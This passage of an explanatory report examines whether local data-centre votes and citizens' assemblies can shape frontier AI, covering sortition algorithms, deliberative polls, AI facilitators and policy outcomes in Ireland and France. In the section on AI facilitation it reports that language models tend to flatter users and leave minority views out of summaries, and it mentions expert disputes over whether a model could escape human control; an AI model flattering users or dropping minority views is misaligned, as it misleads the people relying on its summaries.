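Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity, according to Stanciuc. This figure is closer to an upper limit on lost computing power than to a forecast of it. A state may restrict data centres without stopping their construction, for example by making them pay for new power lines. Plans also overstate what companies will build, since developers often ask several utilities for power before settling on one site.

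Companies can also move, because a model trained in one state can serve users in all the others. A developer refused in Ohio can build wherever land and electricity are available. Moving takes time, though, since a large site may wait years for a grid connection, and even a one-year delay is long compared with the life of a frontier model. If many states restrict construction at once, the remaining sites will become more expensive, and people living near them may start to object too.

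Some of the capacity might go abroad. American companies are already helping build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where residents have no comparable vote. The US government controls exports of advanced chips, so a move overseas would also give the president more influence over where the computing power goes.

A shortage of computing power would not necessarily make AI safer. Companies would decide what to cut, and they might protect the training of their next model while reducing free services or safety research. The richest companies could outbid smaller ones for the remaining capacity, which would concentrate frontier AI among fewer companies. But slower growth in computing power would give legislators and regulators more time, and many people who want AI to slow down would consider the slower growth a success in itself.

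### Bills, water or AI?

Stanciuc reports that 76% of voters in NBC News's exit poll opposed having a new data centre where they live. The poll also found that 56% gave heavy weight to AI and data centres in choosing a member of Congress, but the question combined the two, so the figure does not measure how many people were worried about AI itself.

In reports from the towns, people object mainly to local effects. A campaigner in Trenton complained about noise, water use, air pollution and secrecy. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic impact of AI. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt an "early tremor of a much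 bigger AI earthquake". Since most Americans also tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, many voters were probably concerned about both the local effects and AI itself.

The difference matters because companies can settle a dispute over bills without changing their models. They can pay for their own power plants, recycle cooling water or share tax revenue with the town. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. If opposition falls wherever companies keep such promises, local costs were the main concern, but if it persists, distrust of AI or of the companies is a better explanation.

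### From the building to the model

A siting vote can affect only a company's decision to train a new AI model, and only indirectly, by making training slower or more expensive. It sets no conditions on how the company tests the model, whether it releases it or what customers may do with it. A megawatt cap limits power use whether the power is for a dangerous training run or video streaming. Even if every American town adopted a cap, existing models would stay in use because the data centres that run them are already open.

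A town might approve a data centre only if the company agreed to independent audits of the models it trained there. This condition would probably fail in court. Zoning powers cover land use, and judges generally expect permit conditions to address the effects of the development itself. A noise limit does that, but the safety of a model used all over the world has little to do with the site. The company could also avoid the audits by training the model elsewhere and using the new building only to run it for customers.

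Nuclear power offers a precedent for a less direct approach. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of American reactors, but in 1976 California banned new ones until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that the state's motive was economic. If Congress preempted state rules on AI development but left zoning alone, limits justified by data centres' use of electricity and water would have a good chance of surviving in court. A limit that a state or town openly adopted to prevent dangerous models would be much easier to challenge.

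## Can randomly chosen citizens judge technical questions?

Residents can judge a data centre's noise and water use largely from experience, but few people have experience of testing an AI model. Citizens' assemblies try to compensate by giving their members time, evidence and help before they vote. Members are selected by lottery, but most people who receive an invitation ignore it, which makes the selection harder to run.

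### From 30,000 letters to 108 members

In 2019 six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK to consider how the United Kingdom should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The assembly's report, *The path to net zero*, describes how Parliament sent letters to 30,000 addresses, a fifth of them in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the letters reached about 60,000 eligible people.

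| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Letters sent | 30,000 |
| Eligible people reached | About 60,000 |
| Volunteers in the pool | 1,727 |
| People selected | 110 |
| Members who attended | 108 |

Only about 2.9% of the eligible people volunteered, and the average volunteer had a 6.4% chance of a seat. Highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer, so a simple random draw from the pool would have given them more seats than their share of the population. The organisers therefore set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural residence, and concern about climate change.

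A quota can offset unequal response rates by giving volunteers from different groups different chances of selection. Suppose that 30% of 10,000 invited people have degrees, and that 6% of the graduates volunteer but only 2% of everyone else. The pool then contains 180 graduates and 140 others, so graduates make up 56% of it. To seat 30 graduates in an assembly of 100, the organisers must pick one in six of the graduate volunteers and one in two of the rest. Each group then gets one seat for every 100 invitations.

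Quotas can only select from people who volunteer. To match the population, the climate assembly needed six or seven members who were "not at all concerned" about climate change, but its pool contained only four. The organisers made up for this by seating more people who were "not very concerned". They could not correct for traits they did not measure, such as an interest in politics. An assembly on AI would probably also struggle to recruit people who find the subject dull.

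Members who drop out can also upset the balance. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined 25 assemblies in Canada and the United States and found that young people, racial minorities and people with the least education dropped out more often. They propose using such records to choose the stand-ins most likely to restore the quotas.

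### Making the lottery fair

Choosing a group that meets one quota is easy, but finding even one group that meets seven overlapping quotas can be hard for a computer. Older software filled the seats one at a time and avoided picks that seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid group but did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, found that this method gave some volunteers almost no chance in nine of the ten assemblies they studied. Their replacement, called LEXIMIN, makes the chances as equal as the quotas allow:

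1. It finds a few possible groups that meet every quota.
2. It works out how likely each group should be in the final draw, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance has as high a chance as possible.
3. It looks for another valid group that would raise that lowest chance further, adds it and recalculates.
4. When no other group would help, it does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on.
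5. It draws one group at random, using the probabilities it has calculated.

In an assembly with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the selection algorithm LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance any volunteer had of being selected from at most 0.03% to 2.6%. Volunteers can also check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers converted the algorithm's result into 1,000 possible groups numbered 000 to 999 and drew the three digits live. Each volunteer could see how many of the groups included them.

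LEXIMIN equalises chances among volunteers, not among everyone invited. In the made-up example, giving every volunteer an equal chance would have favoured graduates, and only the quota prevented it. To equalise chances among everyone invited, the method in the 2020 paper by Flanigan and colleagues estimates how likely each kind of person is to volunteer and gives the more reluctant kinds a better chance. But the result depends on the accuracy of those estimates, which few volunteers could check.

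LEXIMIN also raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones, so volunteers can gain a lot by lying about themselves, for example by pretending to be unconcerned about climate change, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) adds that LEXIMIN draws from only a few possible groups, so some volunteers may almost always be selected together. The paper's alternative gives every valid group the same chance, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. It makes individual chances less equal, but the outcome is as unpredictable as possible, which makes it harder to bribe members in advance. Bribery would be a more serious risk if an assembly could block a company's product.

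### What members hear

The climate assembly met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the last three online because of the pandemic. Members received £150 a weekend plus expenses. After introductory talks for everyone, the organisers divided members into three representative groups to study travel, home energy, and food and shopping, so only about 36 people decided the recommendations on home heating.

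Forty-seven speakers gave evidence. Some had to explain the range of views on a topic, while others argued for their own, and members knew in advance which kind of speaker they were hearing. Members questioned the speakers and then talked at small tables, each with a professional facilitator. Finally, they voted on options, some of which they had written themselves and others that experts had prepared. They also commented on drafts of the report.

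This procedure gives organisers several chances to steer the result. The committees treated the 2050 target as settled in their question, so they never asked the members whether it was the right one. Four "expert leads" planned the themes, suggested the speakers and helped shape the prepared options. One came from the Committee on Climate Change, the government's official adviser. The prepared options saved time and ensured that the recommendations could add up to net zero, but they limited what members could easily choose.

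The assembly had safeguards against bias. A panel of 19 people, from organisations as different as Greenpeace and the free-market Adam Smith Institute, commented on the plans and the written briefings, and parliamentary staff had the final say. The organisers published the talks, the briefings and the minutes of the panel's meetings, so outsiders could also check for bias.

Afterwards, 78% of members agreed that the information had been fair and balanced, 16% were unsure and 6% disagreed. That is a good score, although it was the lowest of the nine Climate Assembly UK published. Members would also struggle to notice an argument that nobody presented to them. A better test would run two assemblies on the same question with different experts and compare the results. The climate assembly cost £560,000, so few public bodies would pay for a second one.

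### America in One Room

The best evidence on how discussion changes opinions comes from deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample answers the same questions before and after a discussion, and doesn't write joint recommendations. For one such poll, America in One Room, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned panels of competing experts. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

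*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) examines the 26 of 47 proposals that most divided the parties. After deliberation, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while their support for protecting people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. Democrats became much less supportive of some ambitious redistribution plans. The parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, while the control group hardly changed. The gap over the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy public investment in clean energy, stayed about the same.

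Most of these changes faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues combined the answers on the 26 proposals into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. Across all five subjects, the difference between the participants and the control group did not last.

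Voting intentions, by contrast, still differed a year later. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among participants and by 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", since participants also followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. Some of the gap probably existed before the weekend, because the control group started out slightly more Republican, more conservative and less educated. A statistical model that allowed for these differences still underestimated Biden's support among participants with middling views.

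Fading opinions matter less for an assembly than for an election campaign, because an assembly votes soon after hearing the evidence. But they suggest that members will not promote their new views to the wider public for long. If an assembly's decision surprised people who had not heard the evidence, its members might no longer defend it a year later.

Participants in deliberative polls can learn facts as well as change their minds. In Britain's first such poll, about 300 people spent a weekend in 1994 discussing crime, and they answered factual questions better afterwards, as Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell reported in *Considered Opinions* (2002). Information alone seems to do little, since people who received only the briefing materials barely changed their opinions in the polls that tested this separately, according to a 2021 paper by Fishkin and colleagues. They suggest that people think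 harder about accuracy when they expect to explain their reasons to others.

### Polarisation and confident speakers

Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005, researchers had about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change and other issues in groups with others from their own city. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) that the Boulder groups moved to the left and the Colorado Springs groups to the right. People in like-minded groups mostly hear arguments for one side and feel pressure to agree with the rest of the group.

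Mixed groups, balanced briefings and confidential answers removed much of that pressure in Dallas. Facilitation may help even in like-minded groups. *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015) reports a Finnish experiment in which Grönlund, Herne and Setälä gave such groups a facilitator and rules for respectful discussion. The groups that opposed immigration became more permissive rather than more extreme.

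Confident speakers are harder to control. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker observed 94 groups of five people for *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012). Women spoke for less than their share of the time when they were outnumbered and the group decided by majority vote. Requiring unanimity reduced the gap, but in an assembly of 100 people it would let one member block any decision.

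Climate Assembly UK relied on its facilitators and changed the seating plan every day so that nobody could dominate the same table for long. Afterwards, 95% of members said they had ample opportunity to speak. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These figures are based on participants' own impressions, so they may not count people who deferred to a confident neighbour without feeling silenced.

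### AI as a facilitator

Human facilitators are expensive, which is one reason assemblies are small. Google DeepMind researchers tested an AI system, the "Habermas Machine", that writes a statement a group can agree on. Members of small groups in the UK each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and returned the likely favourite, which it revised after the members criticised it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) that participants preferred its statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. But the mediators were other participants rather than professionals, and the members never spoke to one another.

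Governments have begun to use AI tools for public discussion. In 2025 the technology office of Washington, D.C., adopted one called Deliberation.io. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that such systems could translate, moderate and summarise thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person. They also warn that language models tend to flatter users and leave minority views out of summaries, and they would keep the models separate from formal decisions. An assembly can reduce the risk of omitting minority views by letting members compare the summary with what they said.

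### Can AI replace the members?

A more radical idea is to let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget for AI safety. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

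Most participants preferred to take part themselves, though they liked having an agent better than leaving everything to a single system. They also changed their views more when they joined the discussion. No version put several people in the same conversation, so the experiment cannot show how agents compare with a real assembly.

Some agents also dominated the discussions. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the budget if they were instructed to write at length or to cooperate less. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the other four models tested. People who could afford a better model, or knew how to instruct it, might therefore get more of what they wanted.

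Other proposals would replace real participants with a simulated cross-section of the public. The main objection is that deliberation changes people's minds in ways that are hard to predict. A survey of Republicans before the Dallas weekend would have given little hint that so many would change their minds about refugees. Simulated people may also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues had agents write policies on behalf of invented people, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers had to change the task to dividing a fixed budget to produce any lasting disagreement.

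Even an accurate simulation of a citizens' assembly would lack authority, because nobody in it has to live with the decision or explain it to a neighbour. Simulations about frontier AI could also create a conflict of interest, since the companies under review might supply the models used to simulate the public. Simulations seem better suited to rehearsals, where organisers could look for confusing briefings or missing arguments before the real members arrive.

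### Values and diagnosis

None of this evidence shows that lay members can find the right answer to a technical question. America in One Room measured preferences about policy. In the climate assembly, 95% of members said they had understood almost everything the speakers presented, but nobody tested their understanding. Some theorists expect a diverse group to outperform a smaller group of experts, but Anthis and colleagues cite research suggesting that the benefits of diversity shrink as problems become more complex.

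In the climate assembly's votes on electricity, 95% of members supported offshore wind but only 34% supported nuclear power, partly because of worries about cost, safety and waste. Experts told members how much power a turbine produces, and the members decided which costs and risks they would accept. An engineer has no better claim than anyone else to decide whether cheaper electricity is worth a change to the view from the coast.

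Decisions about frontier AI can be divided in a similar way. Specialists should test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and how often its safeguards fail. Lay members can judge how much of that risk is acceptable in return for faster medical research, who should bear it, and how certain the testers need to be before the model is released.

Testers also make value judgements when they choose which dangers to look for and how to describe an uncertain result. Members therefore need to hear rival estimates and be able to send questions back to the testers. Experts will sometimes still disagree, for example about whether a model could escape human control. Lay members can then decide whether the company must wait until the dispute is settled, even though they cannot settle it themselves.

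## How often do citizens' assemblies change policy?

Almost all citizens' assemblies only advise, so even a sensible judgement may change nothing. Governments carry out many of their recommendations, but favour those that are cheap or that officials already liked. It is much harder to establish how often an assembly has led a government to do something it would not have done otherwise.

### Three meanings of impact

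Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed 131 publications on how mini-publics affect policy. The term "mini-public" covers citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls, and smaller juries and panels of residents. The publications looked for three kinds of effect, and many looked for more than one:

- Policy matches the recommendations (105 publications).
- Politicians, officials or the wider public consider the recommendations (128 publications).
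- The mini-public leads to a lasting change in how decisions are made (16 publications).

Each of these effects can happen without the others. A citizens' panel on energy and climate in Alberta, Canada, got almost no press coverage, but the local council and its staff studied its report carefully when they discussed a new energy strategy. Canadian citizens' juries on transplanting animal organs into people led to no clear change in policy, but researchers who interviewed the people involved ten years later found that health officials had gone on to develop standard procedures for consulting the public. Few studies follow up after that long, which helps explain why only 16 publications cover lasting change.

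### Why a match does not prove influence

The simplest test of an assembly's influence is whether policy matches its recommendations, but a match doesn't show that the assembly caused the policy. In February 2020, when Climate Assembly UK had barely begun, ministers proposed moving the end of new petrol and diesel car sales from 2040 to 2035 or earlier. That September the assembly recommended ending sales at some point between 2030 and 2035, and two months later the government announced a ban from 2030. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak put the ban back to 2035. Both dates match the assembly's recommendation, so this test would count the policy as a success before and after the government changed it.

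The assembly may have made ministers more confident that the public would accept an early date. Only a close study of how ministers chose 2030 could show whether it did. Jacquet and Van der Does describe such a study, by Genevieve Johnson, of a deliberative poll on Canadian energy policy. The policies that followed matched the participants' views, but Johnson concluded that bargaining between politicians and interest groups had produced those policies and that the poll had very little influence.

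The same problem affects any overall success rate. Suppose an assembly makes ten recommendations, six of which the government had already planned, and the government eventually carries out those six and one more. The implementation rate is 70%, but the assembly added at most one new policy. It may also have sped up the other six or made them easier to defend, which a simple count would not show either.

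### How many recommendations do governments carry out?

The most widely quoted figures come from the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), which collected 289 deliberative processes held between 1986 and 2019. The researchers found implementation data for only 55. In 76% of those cases, the authority carried out more than half of the recommendations. In 36% it carried out all of them, and in 11% (six cases) it carried out none.

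The share of processes with more than half of their recommendations implemented could be anywhere from about 15% to about 96%, depending on what happened in the 234 missing cases. The 76% figure is probably too high, because authorities have more reason to publish good results than bad ones. The OECD also included only processes where decision-makers had agreed to respond to the recommendations and act on them, and it counted a village's advice on a park the same as a national assembly's advice on climate policy.

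The OECD's *Innovative public participation* reports that the database had grown to 733 cases in 34 countries by 2023, and that the number of permanent or legally established processes had risen from 22 in 2020 to 41. It gives no new implementation rate. The growth shows that governments find these exercises useful, though some may value them only for the publicity.

A Spanish study has much better data on what happened to each proposal, but few of the processes it covers resemble a citizens' assembly. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from 39 local processes in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011. Eight were participatory budgets, in which residents help decide how to spend part of a town's money, and fourteen were strategic plans. The rest included advisory councils and one-off consultations. The researchers selected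 at most 20 proposals from each process, then used official records, press reports and 162 interviews to find out what happened to them.

Of the 555 proposals whose outcome could be established, local authorities fully implemented 36%, changed or partly implemented 32%, and rejected or abandoned 32%. A council's promise to act counted as implementation only if the council then acted. In most of the 39 processes, authorities fully implemented some of the sampled proposals but not others. They fully implemented none in three processes and all in four.

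Font and colleagues warn that their figures may be too favourable. The worst-run processes often left no records and so never entered the sample, and local officials supplied much of the information. Many proposals were also modest, such as a walking trail from a town's castle, which made them easy for councils to accept.

*The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025) is a newer review that covers climate policy. Researchers at the London School of Economics and Dublin City University examined 121 articles and added case studies from Belgium, Ireland and Sweden. The review gives no success rate because the articles measure too many different things. The researchers found little research on whether mini-publics had made climate policy fairer or governments more accountable. From the case studies, they concluded that strong political commitment, a clear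 purpose and good communication matter.

Published research also leans towards success stories. In *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* (2023), Jacquet, Ryan and van der Does point out that scholars have tended to neglect failures and that many who study these processes also campaign for them.

### Ireland: from assembly to referendum

Ireland has the best-known case of an assembly preceding a major change in the law. The Eighth Amendment to its constitution, adopted in 1983, gave a foetus a right to life equal to the mother's, so abortion was illegal unless her life was at risk. Only a referendum could change this. The main parties were divided over abortion, and their leaders had avoided the issue for years.

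In July 2016 the Irish parliament passed a resolution setting up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. The resolution required a committee of both houses to examine the assembly's report on abortion, and the government to respond to every recommendation. If the government accepted one that needed a referendum, it would have to say when it expected to hold the vote.

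The members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision. In the final votes, 87% opposed keeping the amendment unchanged, and 64% wanted abortion available without the woman having to give a reason, most of them with a limit of 12 or 22 weeks. This surprised many politicians. Polls at the time found majority support for abortion in cases such as rape or a fatal condition in the foetus, but much less for abortion on request.

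The parliamentary committee took evidence that autumn and reported in December 2017. It agreed that women should be able to have an abortion on request up to 12 weeks, partly because a law allowing abortion only after rape would have forced victims to prove they had been raped. It rejected two of the assembly's more liberal recommendations, which would have allowed later abortions for social and economic reasons or for a serious but non-fatal fetal abnormality. In January 2018 Micheál Martin, the leader of the largest opposition party, announced that he had changed his mind and would support the 12-week proposal. The government published an outline of the law before the vote so that voters knew what would replace the ban.

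On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted to remove the amendment. Parliament passed the new law in December, and services began in January 2019.

The assembly probably did not persuade most voters. In an exit poll by the national broadcaster, RTÉ, about three-quarters said they had always known how they would vote. Public opinion had also been moving since 2012, when Savita Halappanavar died in a Galway hospital after doctors refused to end her pregnancy during a miscarriage. Some kind of referendum was likely within a few years. The assembly's clearest effect was on what politicians were prepared to propose. Few leading politicians supported abortion on request before it met, but a year after its report, leading politicians were asking the country to allow it. The committee, which heard its own evidence, deserves part of the credit.

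Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, made up of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair, recommended legalizing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. This is weaker evidence that the convention influenced policy, because the Labour Party, then in government, already supported the change.

### The Irish advice that went nowhere

Ireland's two famous referendums make its record look better than it is. In 2014, 85% of the convention's members voted for stronger constitutional protection of economic, social and cultural rights, such as housing and health care. The government referred the proposal to a parliamentary committee, and no referendum followed. The assembly that considered abortion also reported on fixed-term parliaments, and governments did almost nothing in response.

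Ireland's government followed some of the citizens' assembly's advice on climate change. Parliament set up a special committee to consider the recommendations, and the government's 2019 climate plan adopted several of them. The government raised carbon taxes, which assembly members had strongly supported. It did not tax greenhouse gas emissions from farming, although members had voted for this by 89%. Farming is Ireland's largest source of emissions and a powerful political interest.

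Later assemblies have had less success. In 2022, one recommended that Dublin have a directly elected mayor with wide powers, and in 2023 another proposed a referendum on giving nature constitutional rights. Neither proposal had led to a vote when the parliament's term ended in November 2024.

A third later assembly got its referendum, but the government changed the wording. The assembly on gender equality wanted to replace a constitutional clause about women's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. The government's version only committed the state to "strive" to support care within families. Disability campaigners called this too weak, while others objected to removing the existing clause at all. In March 2024, 74% of voters rejected this version, and 68% rejected a separate change to the definition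 of the family. The results don't show how voters would have judged the assembly's own text.

### France: the promise of "no filter"

The French climate convention had a more direct promise behind it than any of the Irish assemblies. Under President Emmanuel Macron's "no filter" promise, its proposals would go unchanged to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. Macron announced the convention in April 2019, after a national consultation held in response to the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun in November 2018 over a planned rise in fuel tax. The convention's 150 members had to find socially fair ways to cut French greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030.

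The members met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. Lawyers helped them turn many of their ideas into draft legal clauses, which made it harder for ministers to claim later that a proposal was too vague. The members adopted 149 proposals and rejected one, which called for a 28-hour working week.

On 29 June 2020 Macron accepted 146 of the citizens' proposals and rejected three: a 4% tax on large dividends to pay for climate measures, a lower speed limit on motorways, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministries and industries then negotiated over the accepted proposals. In December Macron said in an interview that nobody should treat the citizens' work as scripture. The main result was the Climate and Resilience Law of August 2021, though some measures went into budgets or regulations.

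| Proposal by the convention | What the government did |
|---|---|
| End domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours | Banned them where a train takes less than two and a half hours |
| Make owners carry out thorough energy renovations by 2040 | Banned the letting of the least efficient homes in stages from 2025 |
| Tax new cars weighing more than 1,400 kg | Taxed those above 1,800 kg from 2022, and above 1,600 kg from 2024 |
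| Ban advertising for highly polluting products, including large cars | Banned advertising for fossil fuels |
| Create a crime of ecocide for the gravest environmental damage | Created a lesser offence with the same name |
| Add the protection of the climate to Article 1 of the constitution | Dropped the planned referendum in 2021 after the two chambers disagreed on the wording |

Counts of how many proposals became policy differ greatly because almost every proposal in this table could be classified in more than one way. In 2021 the government said it was carrying out around 100 of the 146 proposals, at least in part. The environmental news site Reporterre found that ministers had adopted about 10% unchanged. Both figures can be right. The ban on flights, for example, is a partial success if judged by whether the idea became law, but close to a failure if judged by how much it cuts emissions,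 since it ended only three routes.

In February 2021, when the bill was before parliament, the members gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring the country closer to the 40% target.

Ministers' earlier plans are a better guide to the convention's influence than either count. In spring 2020, before the citizens reported, the government had already told Air France to give up routes where the train took less than two and a half hours, as a condition of pandemic aid. The 2021 law extended this limit to other airlines, so the convention may have added little. The tax on heavy cars is stronger evidence of its influence. The government left the tax out of the draft budget in September 2020, then reversed its position within weeks after pressure from members of the convention and their supporters. The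 final tax exempted most cars, but it probably would not have existed that year without that pressure.

The convention also had a lasting effect on how France makes decisions. A January 2021 law allowed the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the advisory body that had hosted the convention, to choose citizens by lottery for its consultations. The government then asked the council to run a second national convention, on assisted dying, which began in 2022.

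### What happens when a government ignores the advice?

Governments often hope that an assembly will make a decision more legitimate, meaning people will accept it as fairly made even if they dislike it. Rejecting the assembly's advice could put that legitimacy at risk. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested this in a survey experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, comparing how legitimate people considered a decision when politicians followed a mini-public's advice and when they overruled it. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which prevented them from choosing a convenient analysis after seeing the answers.

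Involving a mini-public made decisions seem more legitimate, but most of the benefit disappeared when the decision went against its recommendations. According to Longterm Wiki's *Research on scaling deliberative mini-publics*, it made no significant difference whether elected politicians or voters in a referendum had overruled the advice. The gains came mainly from people with little trust in politics, whom governments most hope to win back. They would also have the least reason to be patient if a ministry never acted on a report.

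*Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* cites another experiment, by Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023), which found that ignoring a mini-public can make a decision seem less legitimate than if nobody had consulted citizens at all. These two studies suggest that a government gains little from holding an assembly it doesn't intend to listen to, and may harm itself.

In survey experiments, every respondent learns about the mini-public and what happened to its advice, but in real life many people never hear that an assembly met. A government that quietly shelves a report may therefore face less public backlash than the experiments imply, unless the members or the press publicize the decision. Van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* and concluded that the wider evidence on how mini-publics affect people who did not take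 part is still thin.

### What predicts whether a government acts?

The Spanish data are the best available on this question because they let researchers compare proposals that succeeded with proposals that failed. Font and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate each condition's effect while holding the others constant.

| Condition | Chance of full implementation if present | If absent |
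|---|---|---|
| Politicians and civil servants both fully support the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal is cheap rather than expensive | 49% | 24% |
| Money is available from outside the local authority | 49% | 31% |
| The proposal fits existing policy | 42% | 26% |
| The process had facilitators, outside consultants and good information | 45% | 24% |
| The process was a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

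The size and wealth of the town made no clear difference, and nor did its previous experience with public participation.

The first four conditions concern the proposals themselves, and the evidence for them is fairly strong, at least for local government in Spain. Its main weakness is that the researchers measured official support through interviews several years later, when officials might have claimed to have liked whatever the council ended up doing. The last two conditions describe whole processes, so the estimates for them depend on comparing just 39 processes. Councils that paid for good facilitators may also have been more willing to listen from the start, in which case the facilitators did not cause the higher rate.

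Support from officials is the best predictor of implementation, but a public body matters least when it has that support, since the officials might have acted anyway. The 17% is more interesting because it suggests that local authorities sometimes carry out proposals without full support from their own politicians and staff. A recommendation to delay a frontier AI model would probably be harder to get implemented than most of the Spanish proposals, because it could cost companies a great deal and, in the United States, would contradict the president's stated policy.

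Practitioners most often mention commitment from politicians before an assembly starts as a condition for changing policy. The OECD advises authorities to promise a public response and to report regularly on what they have carried out. The evidence that early commitment matters comes mainly from case studies, including the three by Machani and colleagues, and nobody has tested it on a large set of assemblies. The French case shows the risk of relying on a promise alone. Macron made a stronger promise than the Irish government did, but he named no procedure or deadline and could decide for himself whether he had kept it.

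The Irish parliament promised less, but its resolution named the committee that would receive the abortion report and required the government to reply. This is a plausible reason for the difference between Ireland and France, but the subjects also differed. Irish party leaders wanted a way out of an argument that split their own parties, and changing the abortion law cost the state little. The French proposals threatened the interests of airlines, carmakers and landlords, who could lobby ministers for more than a year after the assembly ended. The Irish resolution also required a reply to the report on fixed-term parliaments, but that report did not change policy because no party leader needed the problem solved.

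## What have citizens' panels on technology achieved?

Panels on technology have often faced narrower questions than the Irish and French assemblies did, such as whether to let a laboratory open or whether to finish building a reactor. This makes it easier to compare what officials intended before a panel met with what they did afterwards. The seven cases below come from seven places between 1976 and 2017, and only some organisers chose members by lottery.

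### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Harvard planned a laboratory for this work in the middle of Cambridge. It would operate at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. Some of Harvard's own biologists thought it unsafe. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with the university for years, called public hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 to stop P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Extensions kept the ban in place until the following February.

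The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had rejected two other designs. He thought that on a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. For a board of scientists, he thought it would be hard to find members without a settled view, since the dispute had begun among scientists. Sullivan instead picked residents himself, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. According to Cambridge Day, none of them had done biological research.

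The board had to judge whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory plans and safety reports. Members heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25 more, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most American biomedical research. They also recommended extra precautions, most importantly that P3 experiments use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory.

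On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to put these precautions into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also banned experiments that needed stricter containment and created a city committee to review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. Vellucci had campaigned for a complete ban but voted for the ordinance.

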